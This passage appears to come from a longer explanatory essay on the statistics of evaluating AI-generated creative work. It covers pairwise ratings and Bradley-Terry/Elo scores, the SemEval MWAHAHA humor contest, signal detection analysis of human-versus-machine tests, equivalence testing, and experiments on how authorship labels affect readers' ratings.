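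Raters can also differ in how they answer the probability question. A bold rater may say 90 where a cautious one with the same opinion says 60. The answers don't measure how much better one system is than another, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. Their experiment is weak, but their theoretical point still holds that an average rating is a good summary only if raters use the scale alike and care about averages. Researchers seldom check either condition. In a survey that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, 31 of 38 papers treated the steps of a rating scale as equal, and only one gave a reason.

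### From votes to scores

Comparisons need a different calculation, because how much a win should count depends on how strong the opponent was. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each system a positive strength and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal A's strength divided by B's. If A is three times as strong as B, the odds are three to one, so A should win 75 percent of the time.

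Ratios are awkward to add up, so statisticians work with the logarithms of the strengths, a and b. The strengths are then eᵃ and eᵇ, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Turned around, the formula gives the gap from the share of wins, p:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41. If A wins 90, the gap is ln(90/10) = 2.20, more than five times as large. Because the gap is the logarithm of the odds, each additional win changes it more when the results are lopsided. Going from 60 to 90 wins multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5 to 9.

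Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted win rate, so researchers fix the scale by convention, such as by setting the average score to zero. The differences also add up, so if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should score about 0.81 higher than C and beat it 69 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. With many systems, researchers look for the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable.

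The prediction for A and C can be wrong. For example, if A writes puns, B writes insults and C writes surreal jokes, an audience might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model has only one score for each system, so it can't represent this cycle and will give all three similar scores. A researcher can check for the problem by comparing predicted with actual wins.

Public leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The formula becomes

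P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A 41-point lead means winning about 56 percent of the time, 70 points means 60 percent and 382 points means 90 percent. Chess federations update ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. Ajayi and Mitra avoid this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all comparisons at once.

When every pair of systems is compared equally often, the rating model ranks them in the same order as a count of wins. *HumorGen* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged jokes by 15 models. Two of the 15 had 377 wins and 323 losses each, and both received a rating of 1049.99. The rating model is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

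### The MWAHAHA contest

SemEval, a yearly series of contests for language-processing programs, used this method in 2026 for its first contest in writing humor. According to its home page, *MWAHAHA* (2025), the contest asked for jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese that either contained two rarely combined words or related to a given news headline. These constraints were meant to keep programs from copying jokes from the web. A separate task asked for captions for animated images. Raters saw two texts written under the same conditions and chose the funnier one.

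Anyone on the internet except the entrants could vote in MWAHAHA. Chiruzzo (2026) reminded entrants of this ban in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*. According to the results page, paid workers from the recruitment platform Prolific also voted, and raters could skip a pair. The organizers used a Bradley-Terry model to calculate ratings and estimated 95 percent intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the ratings vary.

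Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to write 50 candidate jokes for each task, then picked one with the model they had trained on people's preferences. The last column of the table shows each rating as the expected share of wins against an opponent rated 1000.

| Language | Place | Rating | 95% interval | Expected wins against a rating of 1000 |
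|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1st | 1041 | 1009–1064 | 56% |
| Chinese | 1st | 1081 | 1031–1127 | 61% |
| Spanish | 2nd | 1091 | 1053–1121 | 63% |

The English winner would thus win 56 percent of comparisons with an opponent rated 1000, and the ends of its interval correspond to 51 and 59 percent. Each rating is relative to the other entries in the same language, so the higher Spanish rating doesn't mean that the Spanish jokes were funnier.

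Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that 37 teams took part and that the organizers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every task. Most of the elaborate systems did only marginally better than the baseline, with overlapping intervals. When one team asked about its place in a forum thread, *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), an organizer replied that the team had tied for first with eight other systems, including the baseline.

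Those ties come partly from the ranking rule described in the organizers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025). An entry's rank depends on how many others are significantly better, and one entry counts as significantly better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. For two independent ratings with equally wide intervals, the rule requires a gap about 40 percent larger than an ordinary 5 percent test would. Some of the nine may therefore really be better than others.

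In the trial, which used earlier submissions, one English entry did stand out. Its rating was 1282 against the baseline's 1096, which implies it would beat the baseline about 74 percent of the time. The nine entries in joint second place, including the baseline, were within 76 points of one another. Ratings in the smaller contests were much less precise. The lowest-rated Spanish entry had a rating of 340 and an interval from −1445 to 455, presumably because it won nothing in some of the redrawn samples, and the model's best estimate for a system without a win is minus infinity.

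Ratings can also bunch together because raters have different tastes or vote carelessly, which moves every system's share of wins toward half. Ajayi and Mitra had a single language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge jokes written for MWAHAHA's headlines, and its choices put Gemini 2.5 Pro 192 points behind GPT-5, a gap that implies GPT-5 would win 75 percent of their matchups. The entries were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with MWAHAHA's, but a single judge with consistent preferences will spread systems out more than a crowd does. MWAHAHA's small gaps mean that the public didn't consistently prefer one leading program to another. They don't show whether the jokes were equally good in any other sense or, since programs competed only with programs, whether people found any of them funny.

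### How many raters and how many items

Small gaps take many votes to measure. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 41-point difference, a researcher needs about 570 independent votes between the two systems. Two versions of the joke writer in *HumorGen* were 4.88 points apart, which means the better one would win 50.7 percent of the time. Confirming a gap that small would take about 40,000 votes. The Bradley-Terry model can also use votes against other opponents, which reduces the number of direct comparisons needed, but tiny gaps still require a lot of data.

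Those figures assume that every vote is independent. But one rater's votes tend to resemble each other, and so do votes about one cartoon, because they concern the same two captions. Suppose 20 readers rate captions by models A and B for 40 cartoons, and B's captions score 0.3 higher on average. There are 800 differences to average, but only 20 readers and 40 cartoons. If R is the number of raters and I the number of items, the uncertainty of B's lead is

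variance = (variance between raters)/R + (variance between items)/I + (remaining variance)/(R × I).

The variance between raters measures how much people differ in their preference for B over A, and the variance between items measures how much B's lead changes from cartoon to cartoon. Suppose these are 0.25 and 0.64, and the residual variance is 2.25. The variance of B's average lead is then 0.25/20 + 0.64/40 + 2.25/800, or about 0.031. This gives a 95 percent interval of ±0.35 around the lead, so B might not be ahead. A researcher who treated the 800 differences as independent would report ±0.12 and conclude that B was ahead.

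| Readers | Cartoons | Differences collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | ±0.35 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | ±0.26 |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 | ±0.24 |

Doubling both readers and cartoons narrows the interval more than multiplying the readers by ten, and it takes fewer than half as many judgments. With only 40 cartoons, no number of readers could bring the interval below about ±0.25, because those cartoons may happen to favor B more than others would.

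Mixed-effects models make this correction while estimating the lead. They combine a fixed effect, the gap that the researcher wants to know, with random effects, which treat the raters and items in the study as samples from larger populations. For votes, the model extends Bradley-Terry:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (b − a) + u + v.

Here p is the chance that a particular rater picks B's caption for a particular cartoon, u is that rater's extra leaning toward B, and v is B's extra advantage on that cartoon. The researcher estimates how much u varies across raters and v across cartoons, and widens the interval accordingly. A result computed without u applies only to the raters in the study, and one computed without v applies only to the cartoons in it, so neither supports the claim that B is funnier in general.

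Bootstrapped intervals raise the same issue. Ajayi and Mitra resample individual comparisons, which treats two verdicts on the same headline as independent. Resampling whole headlines, and whole raters when the judges are people, would usually give wider intervals. If MWAHAHA's organizers also resampled individual votes, the leading entries are even harder to tell apart than their intervals suggest.

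The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters depends on the claim. For comparing two systems, it is usually better to have a few people judge each of many items than many people judge a few. Scoring individual jokes requires many raters per joke. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues describe HaHackathon, a 2021 contest in which programs predicted how funny people would find a text. The organizers had 20 people rate each of 10,000 texts. The number of different raters also matters. Ajayi and Mitra checked their language-model judges against three people on 90 pairs of jokes. With another thousand pairs, they would have learned more about those three people but little about how much readers in general differ.

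Raters who judge whole systems also need to see enough examples from each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this with the image generator DALL-E by comparing pictures made from normal prompts with pictures made from scrambled ones. Raters generally became surer of their preference as they saw more examples, with smaller gains after four. But raters who had seen only one picture of each kind were surprisingly confident, probably because they had no idea how much the next picture might differ.

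## Tests of whether people can tell machine work from human work

Many researchers compare machine work with human work through an indistinguishability test, in which they hide the source of each item and ask raters which ones a machine made. A contest between programs, such as MWAHAHA, doesn't compare their jokes with jokes by people. The idea for the test comes from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange written messages with unseen respondents and try to pick out the machine. Researchers have since applied it to finished works, including pictures in the AI Art Turing Test, poems in a well-known poetry experiment and fiction in a 2026 short-story study. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that this changes the task. Someone judging a finished poem has only the text, whereas Turing's interrogator could follow up a suspicious answer with another question.

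### Labels and pairs

In one common design, raters see one item at a time and label it "human" or "machine." Suppose Carla and Dan each label 100 machine-written captions and 100 human ones. Carla labels 70 of the machine captions and 40 of the human ones "machine." Dan, who is more suspicious, gives that label to 90 of the machine captions and 70 of the human ones. He correctly identifies more of the machine captions but mislabels more of the human ones, and his overall accuracy is 60 percent, compared with Carla's 65.

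Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they say "machine." It assumes that each caption gives the rater some impression of being machine-made, that these impressions follow a bell curve for each source, and that the rater says "machine" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime," is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas:

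d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of machine items that the rater calls "machine." F is the false-alarm rate, the share of human items that the rater calls "machine." The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Carla's d′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78, and Dan's is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76, so they are about equally good at telling machine captions from human ones. They differ in bias, which is −0.14 for Carla and −0.90 for Dan. A negative bias means that the rater leans toward answering "machine."

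A hit rate alone is a poor measure of sensitivity, because people may say "no" out of caution. Nartker and colleagues flashed an unexpected red line on a screen and then asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who said no, 63.6 percent could still say which side the line had been on.

Leaning toward one answer is sometimes sensible, since a judge should say "machine" more readily when 80 percent of the items come from a machine than when 20 percent do. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a test in which language models judged texts after reading one figure or the other. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 percent would multiply an ideal judge's odds that a text is machine-made by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, without changing d′. Schnell shows how much this matters outside the laboratory. If a judge catches 95 percent of machine-written essays and wrongly accuses 5 percent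 of human writers, 95 percent of the accusations are correct when half of all essays come from machines, but only 16 percent are correct when 1 percent do. Many tests use equal numbers of human and machine items, so their accuracy figures don't apply directly to a magazine that receives few machine-written submissions.

Researchers can avoid most of this bias by showing raters a pair, with one human and one machine item, and asking which is which. Raters may still favor the first or second position, but randomizing the order deals with that. Pairs are also easier. A rater chooses the item that gives the stronger impression of being machine-made, and the difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The expected accuracy is therefore

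P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. If d′ is 0.27, d′/√2 is 0.19 and the rater should be right about 58 percent of the time.

| d′ | Accuracy with single items and no bias | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.27 | 55% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

Researchers calculate d′ from pairs in two ways, so published values need checking before anyone compares them. Some treat "the machine's item is first" as the signal and use the formula for single items, which gives a result √2 times too large for the table's last column. Nartker and colleagues correct for this, but *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, a study of confidence in perceptual choices, doesn't. An uncorrected d′ of 0.27 from pairs means about 55 percent correct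 instead of 58.

### What a score near chance can show

Suppose raters correctly identify the machine's caption in 53 of 100 pairs. This isn't significantly above chance, but it doesn't show that raters can't tell the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 43 to 63 percent, and raters who are right 63 percent of the time can clearly detect some difference. If the true rate were 58 percent, a study with 100 independent judgments would fail to find a significant result about two times in three. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. The mistake is especially tempting here because developers usually hope for a null result, and small samples and noisy data make one more likely, as Lerch and colleagues note in their survey of music evaluation.

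An equivalence test requires evidence that there is no important difference. The researcher first decides how large a departure from chance would matter, say five percentage points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a rate of 45 percent or lower and a rate of 55 percent or higher. Both tests succeed if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side. For 53 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 45 to 61 percent, which is above the 55 percent limit at the top end, so the study hasn't shown that readers are guessing.

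Ruling out a five-point departure takes far more data. If raters really are guessing, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80 percent chance of passing the test is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860.

A test that requires 860 independent judgments requires about 2,500 if each rater gives 20 answers and lasting differences between raters account for a tenth of the variation, because answers from the same rater are not independent. Even with 860 independent judgments, the chance of passing is only slightly better than even if the true rate of correct answers is 52 percent.

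The five-point limit is a choice, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says researchers should set and justify such limits before seeing the data. A publisher who would be embarrassed if even a few readers noticed machine-written stories needs a narrower limit than a shop choosing background music. A difference can also be real but negligible by this standard. For example, raters who were right in 52 percent of 10,000 independent judgments would be significantly better than chance but well within five points of it.

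Raters can average 50 percent correct even when they aren't guessing. If half of them were right 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, everyone would be noticing a difference between machine and human work, but the second half would be attaching the wrong labels. Researchers need several answers from each person to detect this pattern.

### Songs in random and similar pairs

An experiment with songs from the music generator Suno suggests that the choice of pairs can also affect the result. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, so the researchers did not write the prompts. The human songs came from independent artists in a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed.

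The researchers made random pairs from ten songs, five from each source, covering pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal. They also made ten similar pairs, each with two songs that shared a genre and scored at least 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity. Fewer than 2.5 percent of possible pairs scored that high. Each listener heard two random pairs and two similar pairs, then a fifth pair as an attention test, made up of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose first line said it wasn't human. After excluding people who failed this test or already knew any of the other songs, the researchers had 308 listeners and 1,232 answers.

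Listeners could name either song as the machine's or answer "both," "neither" or "can't say." They named one song in 57 percent of answers. When they did, they were right 53 percent of the time on random pairs and 66 percent on similar ones. If all other answers count as wrong, listeners were right 34 percent of the time. Comparing that figure with a chance level of 50 percent would be misleading because listeners had five options.

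Listeners found it easier to tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones when the songs were similar. One likely reason is that a metal track and a pop song differ in many ways that have nothing to do with who made them. When two songs share a genre and a general sound, more of the remaining differences may come from the source, such as a voice that sounds slightly wrong. Listeners who answered correctly mentioned vocals, sound and technical details in their comments more than those who didn't.

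The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks from the two percentages. In the fullest statistical model, which allows for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity has a p-value of about 0.10. Simpler models give p-values between 0.0004 and 0.012, but they ignore differences in difficulty between pairs, which matter a lot when there are only ten similar pairs. The analysis also leaves out everyone who didn't name one song, and similarity may have changed who was willing to choose. A forced choice, as in the red-line experiment, would have shown whether the undecided listeners could tell the songs apart.

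Listeners were right in 53 percent of roughly 320 answers on random pairs, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 48 to 58 percent. Figueiredo and colleagues' conclusion that listeners did no better than guessing on these pairs is too strong, because the study doesn't rule out a five-point departure from chance.

A study that pairs items carelessly may report that people can't tell machine work from human work when a better-matched comparison would have shown that they can. It can also make the opposite error. If a model's captions are all 20 words long and the human ones average eight, raters may tell them apart by length. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue the first part of a Czech text and compared its continuation with the original author's, after trimming both to about 100 words. Captions are just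 as easy to match if they are for the same cartoon and similar in length.

Results for one generator may not apply to another. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who knew nothing about the composer rated how human 76 machine-made songs sounded. Songs from Suno averaged 3.64, and songs from Stable Audio, another generator, averaged 2.88. A test of either system is therefore not enough to conclude that people can't recognize AI music in general. The Suno songs in both studies are also at least a year old.

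### Differences that people miss

Raters may score near chance because the machine's work is no different from human work, or because they miss real differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by inverting the Turing test, using language models as judges alongside people. The material came from a psychological test in which people read short stories about situations such as deception or irony and explain a character's behavior. The study used only fully correct explanations from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 (August 2025), so judges couldn't identify the machine by looking for faulty reasoning.

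Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Some were asked to pick the machine's answer and others the human's. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by √2 when they calculate d′, so the accuracies in the table are calculated as Φ(d′/2), which is correct only if judges didn't favor the first or second position.

| Judges | Machine answers by | d′ when picking the machine's answer | d′ when picking the human's answer | Approximate accuracy |
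|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 75% and 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 65% and 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 29% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 85% and 84% |

The true accuracies may be somewhat higher, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair, using only four answers for each order, and adjusted perfect scores to avoid infinite values. This limits d′ to 2.56 even if every judge is right, so GPT-5's scores are close to the maximum.

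People were much worse at recognizing GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's, but GPT-5's answers still differed from human ones. A simple classifier that used 12 features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the source in 98.3 percent of GPT-4 pairs and 92.5 percent of GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers had fewer typing errors and denser punctuation than human answers. Many people still treated length as a sign of machine writing, which had helped them recognize GPT-4's answers but didn't help with GPT-5's. People who often used chatbots did better on GPT-5's answers when they had to pick the machine's answer.

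The researchers collected new human answers for the GPT-5 comparison, which may explain some of the fall in people's scores. The classifier also had an advantage over ordinary readers, because researchers coded redundancy and factual errors by hand. But GPT-5 could tell the answers apart without any training on these pairs, which is further evidence that people were missing a real difference.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When people compared a GPT-5 answer with a human one, their d′ was 0.77 if they were asked to pick the machine's answer but 0.27 if they were asked to pick the human's, even though either choice identifies both. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of what machine writing looks like than of what human writing looks like. A researcher who used only one instruction could have reported either a moderate ability to tell them apart or a very slight one.

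GPT-4's score was negative. When it had to pick the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually the machine's. A judge that is wrong 70 percent of the time can detect a difference between the answers but is mistaken about which kind is human.

### A limit on every judge

No judge, human or machine, can do better than the overlap between the two sources allows. Schnell derives the limit by imagining that someone knows how likely each possible text x is to come from the human source, P_H(x), and from the machine, P_M(x). The best strategy is to guess whichever source is more likely. If both sources are equally common, each text then contributes ½ min(P_H(x), P_M(x)) to the error rate. Adding up these errors and subtracting the total from 1 gives

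best possible accuracy = (1 + TV)/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that 70 percent of a machine's captions and 40 percent of human captions are puns, and that the captions are otherwise alike. TV is then ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the best possible accuracy is 65 percent. A judge can reach it by calling only the puns machine-made, which would produce exactly Carla's results. More practice wouldn't help, because the captions contain no further information about their source.

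The same limit implies that if any judge is right a fraction a of the time, TV must be at least 2a − 1, so one judge who does better than chance is enough to show a difference. For pairs, the two "sources" are the two possible orders, human first and machine first. The classifier's 92.5 percent therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.85 between the two orders, apart from sampling error. A judge who scores 50 percent places no upper limit on TV, so a difference may exist even if every judge tested fails to detect it.

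Nobody can calculate total variation distance directly for stories or jokes, because nobody knows the probability of every possible text. Schnell adds that there is no single human source. Novelists, schoolchildren and scientists writing in a second language produce very different prose, and so do different models and prompts. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, seven automatic detectors wrongly labeled an average of 61 percent of 91 English essays by nonnative speakers as machine-written, apparently because the writing was predictable. Any claim that machine work is indistinguishable from human work therefore needs to specify the people, model and prompts involved, as well as the length of the items. Length matters because reading more of a text can't lower the best possible accuracy and will often raise it, so a model that passes with one-line jokes may fail with short stories.

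### The 2026 systematic review

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize machine-made text, images or voices. Ramos counted 17 studies that reported no convincing evidence that people did better than chance, six that reported that they did, and seven that drew no clear conclusion. Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at this task.

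That probably describes how untrained people perform, but the count is weak evidence that the work is indistinguishable. Most of the 17 studies found no significant difference, which doesn't show that there was none. In one of them, six runners and coaches correctly identified 67 percent of training plans. Another reported an accuracy of 28 percent, but this was the share of machine translations that 20 language instructors recognized. Without knowing how often they mislabeled human translations as machine work, we can't tell whether they were poor at telling the two apart or reluctant to answer "machine".

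Ramos also calculated a confidence interval for each of 34 estimates. Eight intervals were entirely above 50 percent and one was entirely below. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many items each rater judged. Two raters who assessed personal statements for a physical therapy program were 97 and 99 percent accurate, but their study can't count as above chance by this method because even two perfect raters would get an interval from 34 to 100 percent. The method makes above-chance accuracy hard to establish in small studies. It may make it too easy to establish in large ones because it ignores differences between items.

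Accuracy seemed to depend on the type of material. All three estimates for voices were above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Expectations may also matter. In a small study of text conversations, 85 percent of people who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot could tell whether it was, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't know.

Ramos didn't average the results because the studies were too different. The review searched a single database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. Few of the studies concern creative work, but those that do suggest people have some ability to tell machine work from human work. In one, 576 readers of Hungarian stories identified the author correctly 66 percent of the time, and in another, two poetry experts both recognized a machine-written poem.

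### Experience and training

If people score poorly because they overlook differences, they should be able to improve. Milička and colleagues tested this by giving 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts each. Half the participants learned after every pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1 percent correct, compared with 55.4 percent for those who got no feedback. In the feedback group, each additional pair raised the odds of being right by about 5 percent.

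Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Participants without feedback were wrong most often when they were most confident, scoring below 50 percent at the top of the confidence scale. A few were consistently wrong, presumably because they relied on a misleading cue and never found out. The researchers saw no such group among participants who received feedback.

Some people learn to recognize machine-written text without formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine freelancers to label nonfiction articles as human or machine-written. The four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57 percent of GPT-4o's articles but also mislabeled about 52 percent of the human ones, for a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five who often used such models for writing identified 93 percent and mislabeled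 3 percent, for a d′ of about 3.3. The majority vote of these five misclassified only one of 300 articles written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro and people.

Not every heavy user of language models detects their writing that well. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer, and one of the five identified only 17 percent of the articles o1-pro wrote. The study still shows that the texts contained clues that readers had been missing. The inexperienced freelancers treated any fancy word as suspicious, while the frequent users knew which particular words the models overused.

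If most of the items are machine-made, training can raise accuracy by making people more suspicious, without improving their sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell machine-made items from real ones. In earlier experiments with faces, training often improved the detection of fakes but also made people doubt real photographs more often. To check for this, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, measured sensitivity and bias in 32 US intelligence analysts, who judged 40 images before a 30-minute lesson and 40 others after it. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the shift in bias toward calling images machine-made was small and not significant.

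The paper's headline figure, a rise in analysts' accuracy from 72 to 82 percent after a lesson, is too high. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in reverse order. According to the paper's regression, accuracy rose from 72 to 73 percent in the first group and from 68 to 78 percent in the second. The reported gain of nine points is the difference between those two improvements, and it mostly reflects one set being harder than the other. The average improvement was about 5.5 points, and more of it came from machine-made images than from real ones. Every analyst took the lesson, so practice may also explain part of the gain.

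These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and people who learned to spot those models' work may not recognize that of newer ones. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment continued to rely on length, a once useful cue that had quickly become outdated.

### Imitation and quality

A common objection to indistinguishability tests is that a program can pass them by imitation even if its work is poor. Lerch and colleagues give the example of a model trained on music by students. If listeners can't tell its pieces from the students', both may still be amateurish. They add that these tests favor imitation over creativity, since a piece unlike anything a person has written would be easy to identify as machine-made, even if it were wonderful.

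The GPT-5 experiment supports the objection. Every explanation in it was correct, and punctuation and typing errors were among the clearest signs of the source. GPT-5 could have made its answers harder to detect by adding a few mistakes, but this would have made them slightly worse. Ramos also notes that evaluators in several studies of application statements and academic manuscripts thought the machine-written documents were better than the human ones.

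Lerch and colleagues defend the tests, saying they can show whether a program meets the basic standard of a particular style. If people who know Bach's chorales immediately recognize a program's attempts because the harmony breaks the usual rules, its developers have learned something useful. The listeners must know the style, because someone who can't tell a chorale from other classical music will miss the errors. The tests also suit tasks whose whole purpose is imitation, such as finishing a chapter in the author's style.

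The defense succeeds for these uses, but the tests don't measure how good the work is. They don't purely measure its resemblance to human work either, because raters may use quality as a clue. Milička and colleagues asked participants which text in each pair was easier to read before asking which was human. Among participants without feedback, the odds of identifying the human text correctly were about eight times as high when they had found it more readable, apparently because they assumed the more readable text was human. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three.

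## How beliefs about the author change the judgment

Readers in the Czech experiment let their opinion of a text shape their belief about its author, but beliefs about the author can also shape opinions of the text. Researchers study this by giving items authorship labels, true or false, that attribute them to a person or a machine. Because they assign the labels at random, they can conclude that the label caused a difference in ratings. They can't do this when raters see no label and guess for themselves, because a rater who likes a poem and thinks a person wrote it may have formed either opinion first.

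### Short stories with true and false labels

*Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, used six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT. Each of 1,682 adults read one story, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. The readers then rated how good and how absorbing the story was.

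Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher than the human ones for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it, and this belief raised the ratings of ChatGPT's stories by a further 3 percent. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) leads with the finding that ChatGPT stories labeled as human received the highest ratings.

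Separate effects of the text and the label are enough to explain that result. Suppose a human story labeled as ChatGPT's scores 100 for quality, and the two effects add up. The same story labeled as human would score 103, a ChatGPT story with a true label 106, and a ChatGPT story labeled as human 109. On these figures, the text mattered about twice as much as the label.

The label effect is nevertheless better supported than ChatGPT's lead. All six stories appeared under both labels, so differences in story quality largely cancel out. ChatGPT's lead depends on three stories from each source, and three other human stories might have reversed it. Readers with a favorable view of AI also tended to give higher ratings to stories labeled as AI-generated.

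In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify the human one. They were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. The 40 percent score is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that many readers relied on a misleading clue. That clue may have been quality. If these readers shared the first group's preference for ChatGPT's stories, those who assumed the better story was the human one would often have been wrong.

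### Attempts to remove the penalty

Earlier experiments had found a similar penalty for AI labels. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that the label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. Chu and Liu swapped the labels on stories by people and by ChatGPT. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* reports that readers responded worse to stories labeled as AI-written, even when a person had written them.

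Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans then looked for conditions under which the penalty would disappear. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their 16 experiments, which involved 27,491 people over about two years. The researchers kept each text the same and changed only what they told readers about its author.

Raj and colleagues found that the penalty for labeling a text as AI-generated did not consistently depend on whether it was poetry or prose, whether its narration was first-person or third-person, or what emotional tone it had. Alien characters reduced the penalty in one experiment but not in a follow-up. The first result would fit Messingschlager and Appel's exception for science fiction. Raj and colleagues also asked some of 3,590 people to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and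 coherence. Both groups gave lower ratings to the text labeled as AI-generated.

Changing people's view of the program didn't remove the penalty either. Readers who had just seen an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities still gave lower ratings to texts with the AI label. In one experiment, giving the program a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger. Readers were just as harsh when they heard that a person had written the story with AI as a tool. The stories in these collaboration experiments included prizewinning work by human writers.

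Perceived authenticity was the strongest statistical explanation for the lower ratings. This doesn't prove that doubts about authenticity caused them, because the same readers gave both ratings after seeing the label. Readers could have called a story inauthentic because they disliked it.

A lower rating may also have little effect on what people do. In one of the experiments, 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference to their choices, though ten cents is a rough measure of interest. An AI label also doesn't weaken every response to a text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans and found that the messages were as persuasive with the AI label as without it.

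### Favorite pictures in the AI Art Turing Test

Most pictures people see online carry no reliable label, so viewers form their own beliefs about who made them. The largest body of evidence on such beliefs comes from the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted on Astral Codex Ten in late 2024. It contained 24 well-regarded human works, from Renaissance paintings to digital art, and 26 pictures from image generators. Alexander left out AI pictures with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The test asked 11,123 people to judge whether a person or AI had made each picture, and their median score was 60 percent correct. At the end, they named their favorite picture.

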